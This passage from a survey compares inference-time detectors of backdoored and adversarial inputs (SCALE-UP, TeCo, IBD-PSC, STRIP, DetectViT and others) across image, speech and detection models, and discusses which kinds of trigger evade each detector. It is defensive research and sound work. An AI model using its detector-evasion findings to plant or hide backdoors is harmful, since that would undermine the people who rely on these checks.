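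$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\},\qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}$$

If four of the five copies keep their label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious. With five copies, the score can take only six values, so a defender can adjust the threshold only coarsely.

Any pixel value above one third of the maximum reaches the maximum at the first multiplication, and any above one eleventh reaches it by the last. A typical photograph ends up mostly white, and only its darkest parts stay visible. A clean model's average confidence in the original label fell for images with and without the trigger. A backdoored model's average confidence fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for images with the trigger.

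Some classes are naturally more stable than others, which causes false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP, for defenders who have clean images from each class, adjusts the score for the usual stability of the predicted class. In tests by Guo and colleagues with 100 clean images per class, the adjustment raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

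The table shows AUROC for the version without clean data. The last column shows results for a variant that uses increasing amounts of random noise instead of multiplication. The Label-Consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels look correct.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
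| Label-Consistent | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.816 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.698 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.497 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.421 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.724 |

Adding noise detects the visible patches of BadNets and PhysicalBA about as well as multiplying pixel values does, but it performs at chance or below on WaNet and ISSBA, whose faint triggers cover the whole image. Guo and colleagues trained the models for the noise test somewhat differently, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, the difference is too large to treat resistance to multiplication as a sign of general robustness, since an image can keep its label when its pixel values triple but lose it under modest noise.

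### Why a trigger might survive multiplication

In a mathematical argument, Guo and colleagues treat the network as a kernel regression, where each training image adds weight to its own label and images closer to the input add more. Suppose the training data contain each image twice, once clean with its correct label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label. The two versions differ only at the trigger pixels, so those pixels determine which version is closer to the input.

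Let $t$ be the value of a trigger pixel and $x_i$ the value of the same pixel in the clean training image. After multiplication by $n$, the trigger pixel in the backdoored input has the value $nt$. Its squared distance to the clean version minus its squared distance to the poisoned version is

$$(nt-x_i)^2-(nt-t)^2=(t-x_i)^2+2(n-1)\,t\,(t-x_i)$$

If the total over all trigger pixels is positive, the poisoned version is closer and its label gets more weight. The first term is never negative, and Guo and colleagues assume that the second averages about zero, so the poisoned images outweigh the clean ones for every $n$.

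That assumption is safe for a white trigger, because $t-x_i$ is then never negative and both terms favour the attacker, but it can fail for a dark one. For example, if a trigger pixel is 0.2 and the same pixel in the clean training image is 0.6, multiplying the trigger by 3 makes it match the clean image, and the difference is $-0.16$.

The theorem also applies only in the limit where half the training images are poisoned, while the experiments poisoned 5% to 10%. The proof does not account for capping pixel values at 1, which affects most of a typical photograph.

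The effect persists well outside the theorem's conditions. Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 with only 0.4% of the images poisoned, and its attack success rate fell below 70%. SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 on the backdoored images that fooled the model, and above 0.8 when the backdoored images that failed to fool it were included.

They also name two limits of the method. Detection may get much worse if the model has learned the trigger only weakly, and it can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suggest the second limit arises because models fit simple clean images so closely that these images also keep their labels after multiplication.

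### Comparing different kinds of damage

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which applies a standard set of 15 image corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels, and a high score is suspicious.

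With four corruptions instead of 15, the scores might look like this:

| Input | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Backdoored image, uneven | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2.17 |
| Backdoored image, fully stable | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last row shows the kind of input that STRIP and SCALE-UP are designed to detect, but TeCo gives it the lowest possible score. TeCo can detect a trigger only if some corruptions destroy it and others leave it working.

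Liu and colleagues observed this pattern in models with several different backdoors. They explain it by proposing that a model can learn a trigger as a shortcut only if the trigger is a simple, repetitive pattern. Some corruptions mainly damage fine texture and others damage larger structures, so a simple pattern may withstand one kind but not the other. A clean image contains both texture and structure, and loses its label at a similar severity whichever corruption the defender applies. They support this explanation with experiments and leave a formal theory to future work.

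The variety of corruptions matters. TeCo averaged an AUROC of 0.780 with only the three kinds of noise and 0.536 with only the four digital corruptions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. It reached about 0.94 with the full set of 15.

That average covers five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet), each tested with a convolutional network and a transformer. Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and used seven attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, ISSBA, a low-frequency pattern, a learned invisible trigger called LIRA, and an input-aware attack that generates a different trigger for each image. They could not run the low-frequency attack on the ImageNet subset. Averages for the ten combinations of dataset and network ranged from 0.876 to 0.985.

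The lowest single result, 0.682, was for BadNets on a CIFAR-10 transformer, even though BadNets is usually one of the easier attacks to detect. A visible patch may survive so many of the corruptions that the recorded levels become even again. In a separate test on the ImageNet subset, TeCo did slightly better with a 7-by-7-pixel patch than with a 21-by-21 one (0.996 against 0.978), which fits this explanation.

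Liu and colleagues describe TeCo as needing no clean data, since a defender can set the threshold to 1. In a test with roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored images, this threshold classified about 79% of images correctly. Using the average score of 50 clean images as the threshold raised accuracy to about 90%.

TeCo also assumes that the model has a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored GTSRB models to a clean model, TeCo flagged about 55% of the clean images it was given.

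TeCo takes much more computation than SCALE-UP because it makes up to 75 extra predictions per image, although it can stop testing a corruption once the label changes. The computation needed for altered copies is also one of the main objections in more recent work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise it against both TeCo and SCALE-UP in *DetectViT*, and add that methods based on labels don't work for tasks such as image captioning, where the output is free text. Their method instead uses the attention patterns that a vision transformer already computes for each image.

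### Multiplying the model's parameters

In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) trace two weaknesses of SCALE-UP to the upper limit on pixel values. A clean image of pure black and white doesn't change under multiplication, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious. In a bright backdoored image, the area around a white trigger can turn white as well, which hides the trigger and lets the image pass as clean. A model's parameters have no such limit, so IBD-PSC multiplies some of them instead of the pixel values.

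It works on batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. Such a layer standardises a signal $a$ using its mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, then rescales and shifts it with two learned parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large. Hou and colleagues found that changing a single layer could require an unreasonably large factor and gave unstable results, so they change several layers at once, starting from the end of the network.

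To choose how many, the defender adds one layer at a time until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of 100 labelled clean images. If this takes $k$ layers, IBD-PSC builds five models with $k$ to $k+4$ altered layers and averages their confidence in the original model's label:

$$\text{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=k}^{k+4}\hat F_j(x)_{C(x)}$$

$\hat F_j$ is the model with $j$ altered layers. An average confidence above 0.9 marks the image as backdoored. For example, a clean image might get confidences of 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.35. A backdoored image might get 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, which average 0.97.

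Hou and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 network on three datasets against 13 attacks. Their main results cover seven of these: BadNets, Blended, PhysicalBA, WaNet, ISSBA, the input-aware attack, and BATT, which uses a transformation of the image as its trigger. AUROC ranged from 0.972 to 1.000 on CIFAR-10, from 0.940 to 0.986 on GTSRB, and from 0.967 to 1.000 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The strong GTSRB results are notable because the SCALE-UP paper had reported failures on that dataset, among others.

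The defender can load all the altered models in advance and run them at the same time as the original. Hou and colleagues found that this added almost no delay, but it takes more memory and computation.

### Why clean images might lose their label first

Hou and colleagues also explain the effect with a theorem. They assume that the internal features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and argue that a backdoor gives the target class the largest variance because that class includes triggered images from every other class. Very distant points are most likely to come from the widest distribution, so enlarging the features eventually moves every image into the target class. Clean images from other classes then lose their label, while backdoored images keep theirs because they are already in the target class.

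For example, suppose a single feature has mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in an ordinary class, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in the target class. A value of 4 clearly belongs to the ordinary class. Multiplying it by 3 gives 12, which is eight standard deviations from the ordinary class's mean but only six from the target's, so the target class becomes more likely.

The proof assumes the trigger's $L_2$ length is far below 1. A 3-by-3 white patch on a black part of a colour image changes 27 values by 1 each, so its length is $\sqrt{27}\approx 5.2$.

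The theorem also makes a prediction that the experiments don't support. If enlarged features always led to the target class, clean images of that class would keep their label and be wrongly flagged as backdoored. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that IBD-PSC flagged.

| Backdoor | Clean images of the target class | Clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 1.9% |
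| BATT | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| PhysicalBA | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| ISSBA | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| Blended | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 69.2% | 8.2% |

For BadNets and BATT, IBD-PSC flagged clean images of the target class less often than other clean images. Hou and colleagues unexpectedly found that the altered models tended to move these images into classes that were harder to learn. So the theorem can't fully explain why the method works so well on these two attacks.

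The WaNet result is closer to what the theorem predicts, and it is a problem for a defender. If all ten classes are equally common, the rates in the table imply that IBD-PSC would flag about 14% of clean images, even though its AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 is 0.984.

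## When are backdoored inputs no more stable than clean ones?

STRIP, SCALE-UP and similar detectors did well in the papers that introduced them, but they have often done much worse in other teams' tests. STRIP blends an input with clean images and flags it if the predictions stay confident. Zhao and colleagues tested it on five CIFAR-10 backdoors. Its AUROC was 0.957 for BadNets and 0.835 for PhysicalBA, but below 0.5 for ISSBA, WaNet and TUAP.

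An AUROC below 0.5 means that a clean image's prediction usually stays more confident after blending than a backdoored image's, the opposite of the difference the detector relies on. Flagging the least confident predictions instead would raise an AUROC of 0.4 to 0.6, but it would lower the AUROC for BadNets from 0.957 to 0.043. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether to flag the most or the least confident predictions.

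Zhao and colleagues did not calculate exact values below 0.5. Their average for STRIP, 0.658, can be reproduced only by counting each of the three poor results as 0.5, so the true average is lower. They attribute the poor results to the triggers, which are fainter or more variable than the fixed patches of BadNets and PhysicalBA, and note that STRIP fails if the overlaid image covers the trigger.

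STRIP also had trouble with BadNets itself when they allowed few false alarms. The table shows the share of BadNets images that it caught.

| Dataset | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 79.5% | 87.1% | 90.4% |

On CIFAR-10, more than 5% of clean images must have been at least as stable as nearly all the backdoored ones. Ties would explain why the AUROC was still 0.957. If about 9% of clean images and almost every backdoored image had an entropy that rounds to zero, any threshold would flag all of these images or none. STRIP's inventors, by contrast, missed no backdoored CIFAR-10 images at a 1% false positive rate.

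### Different detectors, different failures

Hou and colleagues compared their detector with STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, running all three with the original code and default settings. SCALE-UP flags inputs whose predicted labels stay the same when their pixel values are multiplied, while TeCo flags inputs whose labels stay the same under some kinds of image corruption but change under others. The table gives the AUROC for each.

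| Backdoor | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | TeCo, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, ImageNet subset | TeCo, ImageNet subset | SCALE-UP, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.840 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Blended | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.799 | 0.958 | 0.531 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.618 | 0.926 | 0.932 |
| Input-aware | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.528 | 0.927 | 0.322 |
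| WaNet | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.563 | 0.903 | 0.563 |
| ISSBA | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 0.768 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| BATT | 0.449 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.967 |

The same backdoored images can be unusually stable under one change and unusually fragile under another. On CIFAR-10, ISSBA scores 0.364 with STRIP and 0.942 with SCALE-UP, so its hidden noise seems to survive SCALE-UP's brightening much better than STRIP's blending.

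Detection performance also depends on the dataset. SCALE-UP's AUROC against the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, falls from 0.967 on CIFAR-10 to 0.322 on the ImageNet subset, while STRIP's AUROC against Blended rises from 0.453 to 0.799.

Hou and colleagues were proposing a competing method and left the older detectors at their default settings, so some of these figures may be lower than a careful defender could achieve. In their tests, SCALE-UP scored 0.672 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.918 in its own paper. But the STRIP results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues, who also measured an AUROC below 0.5 for WaNet and ISSBA on CIFAR-10.

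### How stronger noise reverses the difference

In *NCCR*, Shi studies a score called the neuron coverage change rate. It measures how much random noise changes the outputs of a network's neurons, whether or not the label changes. If $N(x)$ is the list of those outputs and $\eta$ is the noise, the simplest version is

$$\text{NCCR}(x)=\|N(x+\eta)-N(x)\|_2$$

As expected, adversarial examples have higher scores than clean images on average. The ranges overlap, so Shi trains a small classifier on the full list of changes instead of its length. On one CIFAR-10 network, a classifier trained on FGSM examples reached an AUROC of 0.997 for FGSM and 0.999 for C&W, compared with 0.900 and 0.918 for attack cost. On JSMA, it reached 0.893, compared with 0.989 for attack cost. JSMA changes only a few pixels, and Shi suggests that noise spread over the whole image is poorly suited to detecting such changes.

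For backdoored images, the result depended on the size of the noise. Shi trained a VGG11 network with a BadNets trigger, a 5-by-5 white square in the bottom right corner, and compared 1,000 clean test images with copies that carried the square. Noise of size 8, where pixel values run up to 255, changed the neurons less for backdoored images than for clean ones, but the difference was small because both scores were around 0.001. Noise of size 256, which made both kinds of image unrecognisable, changed the neurons much more for backdoored images.

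Shi attributes this to the stronger noise destroying the trigger, which could raise the score. Suppose wiping out a clean image changes its neurons' outputs by a total $L_2$ distance of 6. In the backdoored copy, the noise also switches off a separate trigger neuron whose output was 10, so the total change is $\sqrt{6^2+10^2}\approx 11.7$.

Once the noise has erased the picture, $N(x+\eta)$ probably depends little on what the picture showed, so the score mostly measures how unusual the neurons' outputs were before the noise was added. The reversal therefore does not mean that backdoored images have moved closer to the decision boundary. Activation clustering uses much the same information without adding noise, and it did nearly as well in Shi's tests, as these F1 scores show.

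| Backdoor and dataset | NCCR | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.742 |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.645 |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.685 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Blended, GTSRB | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.706 |
| SIG, GTSRB | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.629 |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.649 |

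SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and ReFool adds a reflection. Rajabi and colleagues used a different version of the F1 score from the usual one, which is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct. If half the test images carried a trigger, a detector that flagged every image would score 0.67 on the usual version, so STRIP was close to useless against SIG and ReFool.

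NCCR's own scores of nearly 1 come from an easier task than checking a single query. Shi sorts the scores of a whole dataset into two clusters, then uses the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated they are, to judge whether the split is meaningful. This works only if the dataset contains enough poisoned images to form a cluster, so it would fail for a service that receives one backdoored image among thousands of clean ones.

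The paper also doesn't test the method against an attacker who knows about it, and it ends with a to-do list that includes reporting the running time. The paper says in its introduction that triggers make inputs notably less robust than clean ones, but in its later analysis it calls BadNets inputs significantly more robust. The later account fits Shi's measurements.

Shi adds that faint triggers, such as a Blended pattern with a low weight, are less robust than clean images from the start, but measures the reversal only for BadNets. Rajabi and colleagues found larger average noise radii for Blended images than for clean ones on all five datasets. Both accounts could be correct, because an attacker using Blended can make the pattern strong or faint.

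### Does the change damage the trigger or the picture?

Speech recordings show almost the opposite pattern from Shi's BadNets images. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that backdoored recordings keep their label when someone else's speech drowns out the speaker, but lose it under mild distortions such as added noise, a change of speed or the echo of another room. The strength of a change therefore doesn't determine by itself whether backdoored or clean inputs are more stable.

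A simple model accounts for both patterns. Suppose the picture or recording gives the true class $C$ units of evidence, and the trigger gives the target class $T$ units. After some change, a share $a$ of the first and a share $b$ of the second remain. If no third class interferes, the backdoored input keeps the target label as long as

$$bT>aC$$

Suppose the trigger contributes $T=9$ units toward the target label and the content contributes $C=3$ toward the true class. Blending that halves both leaves 4.5 for the trigger and 1.5 for the content, so the model still predicts the target label. A mild filter that preserves 90% of the content but only 20% of the trigger leaves 1.8 for the trigger and 2.7 for the content, so the prediction returns to the true class. A clean input would probably keep its label under the same filter, so the backdoored input is less stable than the clean one.

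Real networks do not add up evidence this neatly, but the model helps explain why several properties of a trigger matter:

- **Contrast and size.** Small noise barely affects a bright patch but can drown a faint pattern. High contrast does not help against every change. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, show that a Blended trigger on a CIFAR-10 image practically vanishes when SCALE-UP's method multiplies the pixel values by 7, because so many pixels reach their maximum.
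- **Spread.** A change to one part of an image may miss a patch altogether, while a pattern that covers the whole image loses something wherever the change falls. WaNet's trigger is a slight bend in the image's own shapes, and blending in a second picture adds shapes without that bend.
- **Dependence on the image.** ISSBA computes its noise from the original picture, so the noise may no longer fit after blending. Yet STRIP reached 0.962 against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, so a trigger that varies between images can still be stable. *TED++* (2025) describes dynamic triggers as conspicuous, unlike WaNet's, which may be why.
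- **Source classes.** Some backdoors work only on images of certain classes. If blending hides the features of the source class, the trigger stops working even if its own pixels are still clear. In the example above, $b$ might fall to 10% while $a$ is 50%, leaving 0.9 units against 1.5.

Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, a backdoor attack that requires both a poisoned model and an adversarial perturbation at test time. Its inputs could be as fragile as ordinary adversarial examples, since noise that disrupts the perturbation may keep the backdoor from activating.

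Wang and colleagues built their detector to test for both kinds of abnormality. It mixes each recording with clean speech 15 times, at three strengths, and records how often the label changes. It then applies 11 mild distortions and records which ones change the label. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score the two sets of results, and the final score is a weighted average of their scores.

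On a system that recognises 251 speakers, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.979 across seven backdoors. STRIP, which tests only for excessive stability, averaged 0.904. STRIP was almost perfect against three added sounds, including a fixed tone, but scored only 0.762 when the trigger was the echo of a particular room and 0.766 when it was a change in emotional tone.

TeCo scored between 0.048 and 0.210 on six of the seven backdoors. At 0.048, it separated clean and backdoored inputs well but in the wrong direction, since reversing its rule would give 0.952. Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCo's corruptions damaged clean speech more than they damaged the triggers, although their own detector relies on mild distortions having the opposite effect.

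SCALE-UP scored about 0.5 on every backdoor because the speech model adjusts each recording to a standard volume before analysing it, which cancels SCALE-UP's multiplication. On another speech system that skips this step, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98 against a fixed-tone trigger. A stability test cannot detect backdoored inputs if the model undoes the change before making its prediction.

### Results on transformers and object detectors

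Huang and colleagues compared their method, DetectViT, with older detectors on vision transformers. DetectViT leaves the image unchanged and examines the model's attention heads, parts of the network that each weigh different regions of the image. A visible patch tends to make all the heads focus on the same place, while a faint pattern makes some heads focus much more narrowly than others. DetectViT sets its threshold using 128 images, which can be unrelated to the model's task.

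The comparison also includes PatchProc, which alters patches of an image and checks whether the label changes. The table gives the AUROC for attacks on image classification.

| Backdoor | TeCo | SCALE-UP | PatchProc | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT, optimised patch | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TrojViT, several patches | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| BadCLIP, optimised patch | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
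| BadEncoder | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DRUPE | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Low-Frequency | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Blended, optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

TeCo falls below 0.5 on three of the eight backdoors, although it did well on transformers in its own paper. SCALE-UP stays above 0.5 on all eight and scores 0.91 against a Blended pattern that the attacker optimised. Hou and colleagues measured only 0.644 and 0.531 for SCALE-UP against ordinary Blended triggers. The models differ, but the higher score fits the idea that how strongly a network responds to a trigger matters more than how the trigger looks.

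Even where SCALE-UP performed better, it raised many false alarms. In the BadViT test, 458 images carried the trigger and 8,686 did not. SCALE-UP caught 88.65% of the backdoored images (about 406) and wrongly flagged 30.66% of the clean ones (about 2,663). DetectViT caught every backdoored image and raised about 137 false alarms.

Stability tests for whole images do even worse on models that detect several objects in a picture. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven backdoors on three such models and three datasets. Across the six combinations of model and dataset they tested, average AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 for STRIP, 0.55 to 0.60 for TeCo, and 0.46 to 0.48 for SCALE-UP.

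SCALE-UP did worst, at 0.28 to 0.37, against a backdoor that activates when ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, appear together. The trigger is part of the picture's content, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand an increase in pixel values better than the rest of the picture does.

Zhang and colleagues also found that whether images with a trigger are more or less stable than clean ones depends on the kind of change. When they blended different backgrounds into an image, confidence in a false "person" produced by a trigger stayed nearly constant, while confidence in real objects varied. When they added new objects to the foreground, results were less consistent for images with a trigger than for clean ones. Their detector, TRACE, combines both tests and averaged between 0.82 and 0.91.

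### Clean inputs that look backdoored

A detector can also fail because some clean inputs are extremely stable. Hou and colleagues measured how often SCALE-UP wrongly flagged clean CIFAR-10 images in models with eight different backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, it flagged 54% to 94% of clean images from the attacker's target class and 19% to 29% of those from other classes. If all ten classes are equally common, that is 23% to 33% of all clean images.

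Guo and colleagues adjust for the usual stability of each class, which should reduce these false alarms but may also hide the backdoor. A backdoored image gets the target label, so the detector compares it with clean images of the target class, which are often the most stable. If their scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.15, even a perfect score of 1 is only 0.67 standard deviations above that average. This may be one reason the adjustment improved the AUROC so little in Guo and colleagues' tests.

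Pal and colleagues examined clean images with high SCALE-UP scores. Most showed dark objects, whose shapes remained visible after multiplication. A few turned completely white, but the network happened to give the blank image the original label. To reduce both missed triggers and false alarms, they subtract a small amount from every pixel before multiplying and mask out everything except the part of the image that seems to activate the backdoor. The subtraction keeps bright triggers visible at larger multipliers.

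If enough clean inputs reach the highest possible score, no useful threshold exists. *IDEA* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that operate software by looking at the screen. It used 1,000 clean steps to set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. For SCALE-UP, the threshold was the highest possible score in every model, so the detector never raised an alarm. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% with any other type of trigger.

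Stop signs are naturally this stable because their uniform shape and colour let object detectors recognise them confidently against almost any background, much as a backdoored model recognises a trigger. To avoid flagging them, Zhang and colleagues compare each suspiciously stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignore it if the two look alike.

TRACE also uses stop signs to find triggers that make other objects disappear. It pastes a stop sign at many points in the image and records how confidently the model recognises the sign. In a clean image, the confidence stays high everywhere. Near a hidden trigger, it drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely.

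## What do confidence scores and changes to the model add?

Brightening an image can wash out its trigger, and blending can cover it up. A defender can avoid both problems by leaving the input unchanged and either reading the network's confidence or altering the network to see whether the prediction changes.

### Why high confidence doesn't mean a large margin

A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

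$$F(x)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the highest-scoring class for any input, so the decision boundary and all the margins stay the same. But if there are two classes whose scores differ by 1, the confidence rises from 73% to 99.995%.

Resetting the threshold would cancel a uniform rescaling of this kind, at least with two classes, because the inputs keep the same order by confidence. Scores that change faster around some inputs than others are harder to correct for. Suppose the score difference is 2 at one input and changes by 10 per unit of distance, while at another input it is 1 and changes by 1 per unit. If those rates stay constant, the first input has 88% confidence but is 0.2 units from the boundary, while the second has 73% confidence and is 1 unit away. CLEVER therefore estimates how steeply the score difference changes, as well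 as the difference itself.

Malicious inputs can also easily produce high confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) points out that an attacker can control the network's reported confidence, which the C&W attack does with a parameter. Backdoor training encourages high confidence on poisoned images just as it does on clean ones. Flagging low confidence will therefore miss many attacks, and flagging high confidence will stop most clean inputs. The entropy of a single prediction has the same weakness because it depends only on the same probabilities. Entropy is useful in STRIP because the method blends the image first.

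Confidence can still help a trained detector. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) trains extra classifiers on the outputs of a network's last three layers. Each classifier learns when to decline to classify an image, with a penalty if it accepts fewer than a target share. The detector combines these decisions with the confidence of a final classifier. With thresholds that rejected 10% of clean images, it caught at least 89.8% of adversarial examples from every attack tested except PGD, for which it averaged at least 65%. Against attacks designed to produce high confidence, it caught all the examples on MNIST but only 56% on CIFAR-10.

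### Measuring uncertainty with dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Engineers normally use it only in training, to reduce overfitting. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, leave it on while the network classifies an input, repeat the prediction $T=50$ times and measure how much the results vary:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y_t\|_2^2-\left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\right\|_2^2$$

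Here $\hat y_t$ is the list of class probabilities from run $t$. With two classes, if four runs give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.145. Four runs that all gave 0.55 would have the same average confidence but zero uncertainty. The score therefore measures disagreement between slightly different networks, which a single confidence value can't show. In the Bayesian interpretation, each run samples one of many functions that fit the training data, and these functions disagree most where the data least constrain the answer.

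Feinman and colleagues compared each adversarial example with its clean original. They ran BIM in two ways, stopping as soon as the label changed or continuing well past that point. The table shows how often the adversarial version had the higher uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% |
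| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W, $L_0$ | 98.5% | 92.9% |

On CIFAR-10, continuing the attack almost completely reversed the result, and 96% of the examples were no more uncertain than the clean images they came from. Dropout uncertainty, like the margin, is therefore weak against attacks that push an image deep into the wrong class.

To catch these examples, Feinman and colleagues added a density score. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activity of the last hidden layer and $X_t$ the training images in the predicted class $t$. The score is high when the input's activity resembles that of many genuine members of the class:

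$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Of the CIFAR-10 examples that BIM pushed past the boundary, 98.8% had a lower density than their originals. A classifier trained on adversarial examples, using both uncertainty and density, detected these BIM examples with an AUROC of 0.954. Its overall AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10 when images with random noise also counted as harmless.

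*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) found that the entropy of predictions from dropout networks could separate adversarial images from ordinary test images. But *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) found that dropout sometimes fails to capture the full uncertainty of a Bayesian model.

A more serious problem is that stronger attacks can evade detection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that, on MNIST, dropout uncertainty caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with under 1% false positives, but only 75% of C&W examples. An adaptive attack then fooled the detector 98% of the time. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) described density combined with Bayesian uncertainty as the most robust of ten defences against attackers who know the model, but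 Aldahdooh and colleagues list both scores among the detectors that attackers have broken.

### Adding noise to the weights

Changing the weights moves the decision boundary while the input stays still. A linear classifier shows how this relates to adding noise to the input. Suppose the sign of $w\cdot x+b$ decides the class, and $x$ lies at $L_2$ distance $d$ from the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ on each weight changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation $s\|x\|_2$, so

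$$\Pr[\text{label changes}]=\Phi\left(-\frac{d\,\|w\|_2}{s\,\|x\|_2}\right)$$

Input noise of size $s\|x\|_2/\|w\|_2$ would give the same result. Jin and colleagues add their noise only to the fully connected layers near the network's output, so $x$ in the formula stands for the activity of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Their test is therefore closer to measuring a margin in the network's internal features, where a tiny change to the pixels may already have grown large.

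Jin and colleagues adapted the method from an existing detector of adversarial examples. They add weak noise to 100 copies of the network and strong noise to another 100. If an unusually large share of the first set changes an input's label, the detector flags the input as adversarial. Inputs that pass go to the second set. Its noise is strong enough to change the labels of most clean inputs, so the detector flags as backdoored any input that keeps its label. The two tests follow the expected order of margins, which are smallest for adversarial inputs and largest for backdoored ones.

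For the first set, the decision uses a sequential probability ratio test. If $z$ of $n$ altered networks change the label, the test compares a rate slightly below the threshold, $p_1$, with a rate slightly above it, $p_0$:

$$R=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

A small $R$ means the higher rate fits better. With $p_1=0.2$ and $p_0=0.4$, every changed label halves $R$ and every unchanged label raises it by a third. If the defender tolerates a 5% chance of each kind of error, $R$ must fall to 0.053 before the input counts as adversarial, and five changed labels in a row are enough to bring it that low.

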